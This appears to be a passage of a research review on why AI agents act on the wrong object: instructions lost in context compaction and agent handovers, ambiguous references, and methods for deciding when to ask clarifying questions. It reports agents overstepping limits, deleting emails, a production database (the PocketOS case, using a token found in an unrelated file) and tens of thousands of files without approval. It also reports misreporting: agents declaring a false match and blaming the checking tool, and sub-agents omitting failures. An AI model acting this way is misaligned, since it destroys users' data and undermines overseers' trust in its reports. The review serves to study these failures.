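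In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In 100 sessions, they asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message that told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

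The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. The agent deleted emails in 37 percent of those 75 sessions and in 8 percent of the sessions where the summary kept the instruction. When the experimenters repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In the session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary had also changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam, which may be why a reminder didn't always help.

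Instructions about what not to do seem especially likely to be lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 requirements and restrictions before the conversation was compacted. An AI judge found that 81 percent of them survived in the resulting summary. The summaries lost 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

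Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition. A lost prohibition is also hard to recover. An agent can reread its files to find out what it has been building, but "don't touch the production database" may exist only in the conversation.

Repeated compaction makes this worse, because the model writes each summary from the previous one. Salle and colleagues also ran a programming test with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out an average of 0.9 rules, and the tenth left out 1.9. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out about 2.7.

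In a broader set of tests by Wang and colleagues, only 17 percent of instructions survived on average. Those tests mostly used smaller models, though, and placed the instructions in long conversations about other things. The real coding sessions are probably a better guide to what users of leading agents experience, and even there more than a third of the "leave this alone" instructions disappeared.

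Compaction can also keep a phrase but lose its agreed meaning. Suppose the user and the agent have established that "the old backup" means customers-backup-2025, but the summary records only that the user wants the old backup deleted. The agent then has to choose between the two files again, while the user remembers settling the matter and sees no need to repeat it.

### Handovers between agents

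In some multi-agent systems, an orchestrator deals with the user and writes instructions for sub-agents, which may never see the user's own words. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models build other agents, the orchestrator failed to pass on information that a sub-agent needed in 29 of 292 builds. In one case, it told the sub-agent only that the text of a document was "whatever is in the input". Most of these failures occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

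Orchestrators can also send information to the wrong sub-agent. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well 27 models write instructions for a team of sub-agents. In one arrangement, two of the instructions each went about a quarter of the time to a sub-agent that had no use for them.

Sub-agents, in turn, can leave things out of their reports. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a sub-agent is sent to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website but can't open the page because the site blocks automated visitors. Unless the sub-agent mentions this, the orchestrator doesn't know the search failed. The same could happen if a sub-agent looking for the customer backup can open only one of two folders and doesn't mention the other.

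A restriction can also weaken during a handover. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how this happens. Shortening a message can remove part of the restriction or turn an order to stop into a caveat. "Don't delete anything until Maria approves" might become "approval from Maria is pending", which the next agent could read as a note about paperwork.

When a task passes through a chain of agents, each usually writes a note for the next. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) finds that most of the information loss occurs because agents write each note from the previous one. Notes contain conclusions and omit observations that didn't seem important at the time. For example, an agent might write that there are two customer backups but leave out that only one is complete, because nobody had yet proposed deleting anything.

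When each writer had the full record but still had to keep the note to 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70 and 82 percent of the loss on the tasks where the loss was greatest. Keeping the record takes some storage but doesn't use up the context window.

A second agent's ability to catch the first one's mistakes depends on whether they check against anything outside their own conversation. *PARLEY* (2026) gives pairs of agents different information and has them work together. In one session, the agents had to make two grids match, and a checking tool showed one remaining difference. Both agents declared the grids a perfect match and blamed the tool.

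### Lists, project notes and shared views

One remedy for compaction is to store the user's standing instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any such instructions to a list, which the software attached to every summary. The lists preserved 90 to 95 percent of the planted instructions, compared with 1 to 12 percent for the summaries alone. With the lists, models gave the compliant answer 93 to 96 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent, which is close to chance because the questions had only two possible answers. But the list preserves the user's wording, so an instruction like "keep the old one" is of little use unless someone has added the name of the file.

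*Project notes* are files, often called AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads to learn some of the history the user already knows. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents and found that they generally followed the notes but took more steps, cost more, and didn't complete significantly more tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the extra cost at roughly 20 percent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no detectable gain in correctness on three Python projects, although the experiment was too small to rule out an improvement of less than 10 to 15 percentage points.

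These results are only limited evidence against using notes to clarify ambiguous instructions, because the studies measured success on programming tasks, where the agent can find much of what it needs in the code. They didn't test whether a note helps an agent choose between two similar files. A note such as "customers-old-backup is the only complete copy" gives the agent information it might not discover by itself, and agents tend to follow specific instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* recommends limiting notes to instructions that go beyond what the code already shows.

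The user can also see the agent's work, usually as a running log of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they had a long log with summaries in between. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

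In the Lego experiment, where seeing the work helped so much, the directors only had to look at one block at a time, just as the builder was about to place it. A user with a log of several hundred steps, however, has to find the step that matters, and may not get to it until after the agent has deleted the file.

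## How an agent picks the object it will act on

To pick an object, an agent reads the user's phrase, sometimes lists what exists, compares what it has found with the phrase and the conversation, and writes one *identifier* into a tool call. An identifier is the exact name, path or code that software uses to find an item. A deletion tool requires one, so the agent has to supply it even if it lacks good grounds for its choice. In a log of several hundred steps, a wrong deletion may be a single line containing a tool call with the wrong file name.

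### The same request, with and without a listing

Suppose the user asks the agent to delete the old customer backup, and the agent starts by listing the storage. The listing shows the names, dates and sizes of both files, and the conversation may help the agent choose between them. If the user complained earlier that last year's copies take up too much space, they probably mean the 2025 file, though the agent can still choose wrongly.

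Another agent skips the listing. It may have seen the name customers-old-backup in a script it read earlier in the session, or it may have guessed the file name from the user's words. It passes that name to the deletion tool, which deletes the file because one with that name happens to exist. If the name had been slightly different, the tool would have returned an error and the agent would have had to look in the storage.

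In Babu and Indukuri's notation, the agent picks the item with the highest score, ê = arg max s(m, e, S), from the items e in the candidate set C(m, S). The score s, between 0 and 1, represents how confidently the agent matches item e to the phrase m. Their safeguard lets the agent act only if the highest score is above a threshold and beats the runner-up by a set margin. If the agent gives customers-old-backup 0.8 and the 2025 file 0.7, and the margin has to be more than 0.2, the agent stops. If it never found the 2025 file, there is no runner-up, and the same 0.8 may be enough for it to act.

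### Filling in what the user left out

An agent can also invent a value for a tool call. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Ask* that language models tend to "arbitrarily generate the missed argument" when an instruction lacks something the tool needs. If a user asks about today's weather without naming a place, a model may make one up.

In one study, ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 real web services, and researchers sorted the faulty ones by type of problem. Of the faulty requests, 56 percent left out key information, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17.3 percent contained a mistake, such as a mistyped password, and 15.3 percent asked for something the tools couldn't do. Only 11.3 percent had several possible referents. The volunteers were given a list of services to write for, so the proportions may differ for people working with their own files.

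They then built a test called Noisy ToolBench by putting the same four kinds of fault into 200 clear instructions. On instructions with several possible referents, GPT-4o asked the expected question 18 percent of the time and made the right tool calls 28 percent of the time. When a prompt told it to check each instruction and ask about any problem before calling a tool, those figures rose to 80 and 46 percent. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 0 to 76 percent on questions and from 16 to 54 percent on calls.

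These models are old now, but the gap between the two figures is still interesting. Even with the prompt, the models often asked the right question and then failed to make the right calls. After the user answers, the agent still has to turn the answer into an identifier.

Wang and colleagues consider multiple referents harder to detect than missing information. A plausible reason is that an agent can spot a missing value by checking the tool's description. If an alarm tool requires a time and the user gave none, the agent has an empty field. A phrase like "the old customer backup" fills the field even if it matches several backups, so nothing looks incomplete.

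### The candidate that stands out

When agents do have several candidates, they don't necessarily choose among them for good reasons. *RAcQUEt* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) provides the clearest measurement, using 500 questions about photographs that each contain several possible referents, such as "What color is the bus?" for a street with three buses. It excludes photographs in which one candidate is obviously more prominent. Four people answered 25 of the questions, and 91 percent of their answers acknowledged the ambiguity, either by asking which one or by describing several. The best model on this measure, GPT-4o, did so 43 percent of the time.

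Testoni and colleagues then looked at which object three of the models picked when they described only one. In 76 to 78 percent of cases it was the largest candidate or the one nearest the centre of the picture, compared with the 44 to 52 percent expected from random choice. So small differences in size and position, which the question writers had tried to avoid, seem to have influenced the choice.

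A further test supports this. The researchers generated 45 images of two people of similar size, about equally far from the centre, and asked what "the person" was wearing. Two of the three models, GPT-4o and Molmo, acknowledged the ambiguity in all but one case. Results were similar with 20 real photographs, cropped to make the two people similarly prominent. The third model, LLaVA, still usually described just one person.

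When Testoni and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, 69 percent of GPT-4o's responses mentioned more than one possible referent at some point. But even for the best of the three models, only 16 percent of final answers mentioned the ambiguity. An agent's log could similarly list both backups and then show that one was deleted, with no reason given.

These are 2024 models answering questions about pictures, and stored files have no position in a picture. For a file, the nearest equivalent to position is probably how closely it matches the user's words or how recently it came up. Customers-old-backup closely matches the user's words and could easily be the file that came up most recently.

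Evidence from agents that change things is more recent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch of a project or rolling back a release. Each task's files and correct action stayed the same, but the instruction varied in how precisely it identified the object, from a full unique name to a phrase like "the old one".

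Among runs in which the agent acted, it touched a wrong object 9.6 percent of the time with the full name and 75.1 percent with the vaguest phrase, about as often as if it had picked at random from four candidates. Ji and colleagues report from the logs that agents inferred a plausible object from the surrounding context and went ahead without confirming it. Agents acted only somewhat less often when the wording was vague, in about 71 percent of runs with the full name and 60 percent with the vaguest phrase. The rate hardly changed when the instruction placed the same operation on a shared or production system, where mistakes would spread.

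The experimenters turned off approvals and mostly used small models, so 75 percent is not an estimate of what happens in a typical company. But the comparison between a full name and a vague phrase is sound, because nothing else about the task changed.

Giving an agent the list of candidates isn't enough for it to resolve an ambiguous phrase. In an experiment by Babu and Indukuri with 60 tasks and five models, agents acted on the wrong item in 26 percent of runs, whether or not the software first retrieved the candidates for them. They never chose the wrong tool. In one kind of task, the user wanted an old launch-plan document deleted, but there were several, and the models called the deletion tool on one of them. The agents weren't allowed to ask questions, so they had no way to succeed on tasks like that one. The results are therefore very weak evidence of what the same models would do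 if they could ask the user.

### Taking a name as proof

An agent that treats the word "old" in customers-old-backup as evidence of age has confused a name with a property. The word may refer to the old customer system, as in this case, or to a file that was going to be old by the following month. Similarly, a folder called "temp" may have been in use for years, and customers may now depend on a server called "test".

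Babu and Indukuri's results may include an example of this. The agents that had to act without asking did worst on calendar tasks where the right event depended on its date or on which occurrence the user meant. They chose wrongly in 90 to 100 percent of those runs, often by rescheduling an internal launch-sync meeting when the user meant the launch event, which shares the word "launch". This is weak support, because when five models nearly all give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. The same agents made no errors on tasks with several versions of a document, which suggests that they could use an item's details when those details were enough to identify it.

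One method in that experiment required agents to record their evidence for each choice, such as a title, an owner or a timestamp. For the backups, a record with only "name contains 'old' and 'backup'" would show a reviewer that the agent never looked at the date. Keeping a record didn't improve the results, though. Agents made no wrong choices with or without it, and those using only the threshold and margin completed slightly more tasks.

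Dates can also mislead an agent, because copying or moving a file sometimes gives it a new date. A backup dated last week might hold data from three years ago. An agent would have to compare the two files' contents, or at least their sizes, to learn that customers-old-backup is the only complete copy.

### Identifiers that cover too much

Even an agent that has picked the right item can be wrong about what its identifier includes. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how the coding agent Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders, "tests/", "patches/" and "plan/", and then "~/", shorthand for the user's entire home directory. Someone skimming the command could easily miss that last entry, because it is only two characters long and follows three reasonable folder names.

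The problem is worse when the item is a setting that many other things depend on. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents exceeded the task's scope in 14 to 38 percent of runs on tasks involving self-contained items such as files, branches and build outputs. The figure was 60 percent for deployment and traffic control and 77 percent for infrastructure settings. An agent that changes a routing rule for one service may also redirect requests for others, although the rule's identifier doesn't indicate this.

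### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-known case of this kind happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with one call to the company's hosting provider, Railway.

Accounts differ on how the database deletion relates to the agent's instructions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an error in staging that should have stayed there but reached production storage. Techzine reports that the agent intervened without explicit instructions. Ji and colleagues cite the case as an underspecified instruction, in which the user meant only the staging environment but the instruction didn't enforce that limit.

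Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage that works much like a disk. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also authorised deletions. The agent's call identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", and nine seconds later the database was gone.

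Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. It added, "you never asked me to delete anything". Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also writes, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database".

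The agent's explanation may not match whatever produced the deletion, because a model that explains an earlier action writes a new text based on the log. But Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody requested the deletion, so that claim doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. They agree on this despite a public dispute over Railway's tokens. Crane complained that the tokens couldn't be restricted, and Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though he admitted that the product didn't make the choice obvious.

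So this was mainly a case of the agent doing something it hadn't been asked to do. Neither man mentions any phrase in the instructions that referred to a volume, so there was nothing for the agent to misread. Ji and colleagues are right that nothing confined the agent to staging, but a more precise description of the task would not obviously have helped. Crane says the project already had rules against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

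The agent still mistook a referent, but in a step it had added itself. It apparently assumed that the identifier referred to storage used only by staging. Abdelwahab calls it a production volume, while the agent's reply raises the possibility that staging and production shared it. Neither account settles whether the agent picked the wrong object, because the volume belonged to production alone, or picked a shared volume whose identifier covered more than it assumed.

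The two mistakes call for different checks. If the agent had written "I am going to delete a storage volume to fix the login problem", Crane could have refused without knowing which volume it was, because he didn't want any volume deleted. But if he had asked the agent to delete the staging volume, it could have read the request back word for word, Crane would have said yes, and the production data would still have been lost. To prevent that, the agent needed to find out what else was using the volume before reading the request back.

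PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the database.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* has "allegedly" in its headline. All the details come from the developer, so they are less reliable than those of the PocketOS case, where the hosting company confirmed the deletion.

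According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer wanted to repair software that analyses stock-options data through a series of jobs. The agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. For the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project, called a mirror, and began by clearing out the old one.

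The old mirror contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer, in this case the developer's live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted what it found there, including the data that Git, the version-control program on the same machine, needed to restore anything. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent had written its own cleanup script in Python, with a safeguard against following symbolic links, which also point to other locations. The safeguard didn't stop the script at junctions. If that is right, the agent had anticipated the general danger but guarded against the wrong kind of link.

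Unlike Crane, this developer had given the agent a job that required deleting about 7,300 of the files. The instruction to leave the originals alone was clear. The agent had the right folder and the right procedure but was mistaken about where the folder led. If it had asked "Do you mean the old mirror?", the developer would have truthfully answered yes, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

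The mirror held 7,332 ordinary files, but the cleanup removed 55,550. If the script had first listed what it was going to delete, the agent could have compared the two counts and stopped without the developer's help.

### What the agent can find out for itself

Much of this uncertainty is about facts the agent can check without changing anything. A *read-only lookup* retrieves information and leaves the items as they are. A *dry run* simulates a command and reports what it would do. The table shows how these checks apply to the cases above.

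| What is uncertain | How the agent can check | Where the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there are other backups | List every storage location it can reach, and search by type and date as well as by name | It can't see a copy in an account it has no access to |
| Which backup is older, and which is complete | Read the dates and compare sizes or contents | A date may only show when someone moved the file |
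| Whether a volume belongs to staging or production | Ask the hosting service which systems use it | The service may not have a record of every use |
| How much a command will delete | Do a dry run and compare the count with the expected number | The dry run may treat links differently from the real command |
| Which backup the user meant | Reread the conversation | The user may never have mentioned anything that separates them |
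| Whether the user still needs a file | None | Only the user, or someone they work with, knows |

A unique identifier, such as a full path or a volume code, ensures that the software acts on exactly one item, which is useful when two tables are both called "orders". It doesn't ensure that this is the item the user meant. The identifier "3d2c42fb" was exact, but a person reading it could not have told whether it referred to staging or production.

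Looking things up also has risks. The PocketOS agent found its token by searching through files unrelated to the task. An agent trying to identify a backup needs to read names, dates and contents, but has no reason to collect passwords.

Still, an agent can spare the user some questions by examining the candidates first. In Babu and Indukuri's experiment, agents that had to act immediately completed 74 percent of the tasks correctly, while those with the threshold and margin completed 32 percent and held back on the rest. So in at least 42 percent of runs, the cautious agent stopped on a task that the same model could complete correctly with the information it had. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, but an agent could probably have settled many of the cases by looking more closely.

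Lookups reveal only the properties of the candidates, and the agent may need to know something about the user. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, illustrate this difference with a game based on shopping conversations. The assistant has a list of items, for example several jackets, with the brand, price and available sizes of each, but only the customer knows which jacket they have in mind. If the assistant guesses among n equally likely jackets, it has a 1/n chance of being right, and rereading the list doesn't improve those odds. The customer can rule out most of the jackets by naming a brand.

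An agent that doesn't recognise this point may keep searching for a long time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five recent models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and versions with something vague or missing. When the gap concerned context, such as which data source to use, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) than with complete instructions, and they were no more successful. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents spent some of this effort finding and comparing possible sources. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so they could only search or guess. When a user is available, an agent has little reason to keep looking once it has listed both backups, read their dates and found nothing in the conversation to separate them.

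## When a question is worth asking, and which question

Suppose an agent has listed both backups, read their dates and reread the conversation, and is now fairly sure which one the user means. It could delete that file or ask first. The better choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, and on how the harm from a mistake compares with the inconvenience of a question.

Let p be the probability that the most likely candidate is the right one, W the loss from acting on a wrong one, and Q the loss from asking a question that settles the matter. An agent that acts at once is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)W. An agent that asks first always loses Q but then acts correctly. Asking is therefore better when (1 − p)W > Q, or equivalently, 1 − p > Q/W.

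If an agent deletes the only complete copy of the customer data, rebuilding it might take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. A two-minute question takes 1/1,200 of that time, so asking saves time on average once the chance of error passes 1 in 1,200. Even an agent that is 99.9 percent sure should ask, because acting at once would lose 2.4 minutes on average. But opening the wrong file wastes perhaps ten seconds, so a two-minute question would take longer than the mistake even if the agent were certain to be wrong.

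W, the loss from a wrong guess, depends on what the agent would do without asking. Deleting the 2025 file by mistake might lose nothing important, so an agent inclined to delete that file has less reason to ask than one inclined to delete customers-old-backup. An agent can also lower W by moving the file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. If restoring the file would take ten minutes, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 1 in 5.

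Q varies too. If the user is away for an hour and the agent has nothing else to do, Q is 60 minutes, and the threshold for the permanent deletion rises to 1 in 40. This is one reason it matters when the agent asks during a long task.

### When the answer may be wrong

The calculation so far assumes that asking always resolves the ambiguity, but the user may misremember or misread, or the agent may misapply a correct answer. Let e be the chance that the agent still acts on the wrong file after asking. The expected loss from asking is then Q + eW, so asking is worthwhile when 1 − p > Q/W + e. If e is 1 percent, the threshold for the 40-hour deletion rises from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 92. Almost all of the new threshold comes from e, so at these stakes making the question clearer helps far more than making it quicker.

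The formula assumes that the agent follows the user's answer, but the agent can also weigh the answer against what it already knows. Suppose it is 99.5 percent sure that the user means the 2025 file, and users name the wrong file 1 time in 100. It asks, and the user names customers-old-backup. If the agent asked in 100,000 such situations, the user would mean customers-old-backup in 500 of them and name it in 495 of those. In the other 99,500, the user would name it by mistake 995 times. That answer is therefore right in only 495 of 1,490 cases, or about a third. The agent should ask again before it deletes anything, preferably describing the file differently.

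### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule above applies decision theory, and researchers used similar calculations in software assistants in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether they wanted one, or did nothing.

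Horvitz gives each action two utilities, one for when the user has the goal G and one for when they don't. With p as the probability of the goal, the expected utility of acting is p·u(A, G) + (1 − p)·u(A, ¬G). Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the assistant picks whichever option scores highest. Here is an example with invented utilities:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
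|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, doing nothing is best below a probability of 22 percent, asking is best between 22 and 86 percent, and acting is best above 86 percent. The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves.

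When LookOut couldn't work out which day a message meant, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. If a system is unsure, Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly. For the backups, an agent could prepare the deletion and leave the last step to the user.

In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, Paek and Horvitz (2000) applied the same approach to grounding. They observe that people seem to compare the trouble of asking for clarification now with the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Their Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desks at Microsoft's headquarters, estimated whether the visitor was speaking to it, whether it had heard the words, and whether it had understood the request. When one visitor asked it to contact Fred Smith, the speech recogniser transcribed "Can you contact him?" as "way you contact in". The system still rated its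 understanding as good enough and said it would call him.

*Grounding Criterion* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000), a companion report, sets out to formalise what "well enough for current purposes" means. The cost rule gives one simple definition. For the 40-hour deletion with a two-minute question, it requires a chance of error below 1 in 1,200. A receptionist that calls the wrong Fred can tolerate a higher chance of error, because it can apologise and call another.

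### Choosing the question

Once an agent has decided to ask, it needs a question that separates the candidates. Information theory measures uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. With n equally likely candidates this is log₂ n, so four equally likely files have an entropy of 2 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

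Suppose two of the four files are from last year and two are from this year. If the agent asks which year the user means, either answer leaves two files, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1. If the agent instead asks "Do you mean customers-old-backup?", there is a one in four chance that the user says yes and no uncertainty remains. If the user says no, three files remain, with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this question removes only 0.81 bits.

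If the agent keeps asking until one file is left, splitting the files evenly always takes two questions, while asking about them one at a time takes 2.25 on average. But if it can ask only once and must then guess, either kind of question gives it a 50 percent chance of choosing the right file. It could also name all four files in a single question and gain the full 2 bits, provided the user can tell them apart.

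Information gain doesn't take the stakes into account. If two of the files are identical copies, finding out which one the user means yields information but changes nothing that matters. Paek and Horvitz instead choose questions by *value of information*. For each possible answer, the system works out the expected utility of the best action it could then take, and averages these across the answers. A question has no value if the same action would be best whatever the user answered. An exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of questions, so systems often look only one question ahead.

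The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) points out that people remember some features of an object better than others, and that questions about features they can't recall may bring wrong or uncertain answers. The paper's robot works from a photograph and picks the attribute, such as colour, shape or printed text, with the highest information gain. If several attributes tie, it uses a ranking based on a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at an object, closed the picture and ranked the features they found most memorable.

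Terashima and colleagues report that the robot identified the right object 88.5 percent of the time in a test built from 120 scenes. They tested only the first question in each scene. The same tie arises with the two backups, because the date and the checksum each tell them apart perfectly and yield 1 bit. A user can answer a question about the date, but probably not one about the checksum. Using the survey only to break ties may be too cautious, because an easy question that yields slightly less information could still be better.

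An agent can also learn from making a suggestion. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) computes the expected information gain both for asking a question and for committing to one candidate, which the user can accept or reject. With four equally likely candidates, a suggestion yields the same 0.81 bits as any question about a single file. This works well for recommending a product, but when deleting a file, the agent has to make the suggestion before it acts, because a user who rejects it afterwards has already lost the file.

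### A shopping game with a price on questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game directly tests when to ask. They built it from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping conversations set in pictured stores. The assistant gets a list of items that includes each one's position in the picture but not its colour or pattern. It can ask up to three questions, each about one attribute, and a script replies with the true value. The assistant must then name an item.

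A right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1, so a mistake scores 2 points less than a right answer. Under the basic rule, a question that settles the matter is worth asking when (1 − p) × 2 > 0.1, that is, when p, the probability that the agent's best guess is right, is below 0.95. With two equally likely items, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one decisive question and then answering scores 0.9.

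The test set has 2,483 episodes, of which 1,701 need no question. To measure how many questions the others need, Khebour and Krishnaswamy used an oracle, a program that is given the right item and keeps asking about whichever attribute best splits the remaining candidates.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, with no extra training. It asked no question in 73.9 percent of the ambiguous cases, yet asked one in 51.9 percent of the cases that needed none. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 when it was told to answer immediately and never ask.

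Most of the model's "questions" weren't meant to clarify anything. In a smaller development set, 368 of its first replies counted as questions, but 234 were offers, such as adding an item to the cart, and only 6 asked which item the customer meant. The prompt had told the model to act as a shopping assistant, without mentioning that it had to identify an item or that questions carried a penalty. So the 73.9 percent reflects the model's default behavior more than its ability. When the prompt made it ask exactly one question every time, its reward rose to 0.684, even though most of those questions were unnecessary.

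Khebour and Krishnaswamy then compared four ways of training the model. In imitation, it learned to copy the oracle's decisions. The other three used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns, and all started from the imitation-trained model:

- GRPO runs four complete conversations for each case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every turn in a conversation gets the same credit, so a useless question can share the credit for a useful one.
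- ArCHer trains a second component, a critic, to estimate how much each question or answer is worth. In this version, the critic also decides whether to ask or answer.
- BACE, the new method, leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged and has it draft both a question and an answer. A separate program tracks which candidates the replies have left open, and a trained chooser uses that list to pick one of the drafts.

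The last two columns of the table show how often each model named the right item after exactly as many questions as the oracle needed.

| | Average reward | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.486 | 2% | 2% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 86% | 48% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66% | 25% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62% | 20% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 56% |

When a case needed several questions, BACE did clearly better than the other two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, which often stopped one question too early. In one of GRPO's five training runs, the model almost stopped asking second questions. But BACE's overall lead over imitation is only 0.002, and just 48 test cases needed three or more questions. BACE also took five to six times as much computing time as imitation, in addition to the imitation training it depends on.

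The model learned when to ask more easily than what to ask. After imitating the oracle on only 150 cases, it asked at almost exactly the right times, but it was right in only about a third of the cases that needed several questions. One of BACE's failures shows why the choice of question matters. A customer asked the price of "that one over there", which could have meant any of 39 items. The imitation-trained model asked about customer reviews, which left two items, and then about sizes, which left one. BACE asked whether the item was on the left or right, which left 20, and then whether it was at the top or bottom, which left 10. It wasted its last question by asking about left and right again, and guessed wrong.

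Deciding whether to ask is easier in the game than in practice. The assistant receives the full list of candidates, which has only one item when no question is needed, so it can decide by checking whether the list has more than one. More than 99 percent of the trained BACE chooser's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remained. That rule is sensible here, because with two equally likely candidates p is at most 0.5, far below the 0.95 threshold. But the game hardly tests whether a model can judge when a small doubt justifies a question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also note that their scripted user always answers exactly, while real users can be vague or wrong.

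### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

BACE bases its reward on the final answer and uses information gain only as an input to its decision. Two other methods from 2026 reward the model for the information itself. Both compare the probability a model assigns to the right answer with and without the user's reply.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. The reward is the change in the average log-probability per token of the user's true goal from before the exchange to after it. Not asking earns zero, and a question that only distracts the model earns less than zero. They also had to make the simulated user less helpful, because the model learns to ask vague questions if the user reveals the goal in reply to any of them.

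Deng and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6 percent without questions to 27.3 percent when the small model asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0 percent. As they let the small model ask more questions, the success rate rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

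The gains are modest, and the airline test had only 50 tasks. Unclear instructions also seem to cause only a small part of these agents' failures. One agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 15.4 percent of the time with vague instructions and 18 percent when it had full instructions from the start. Deng and colleagues' question-asking model also steps in only after the agent has called a tool and seen the result, so it can help after a failed search but is too late to stop the agent from deleting a file.

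*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) adds a separate reward for deciding when to ask. Its method, CIGAsk, measures information gain with a frozen copy of the model, so that the measure doesn't change as the model learns. It also adds 0.3 for asking when a request is ambiguous, subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask then or for asking when the request is clear, and gives 0 for not asking when the request is clear.

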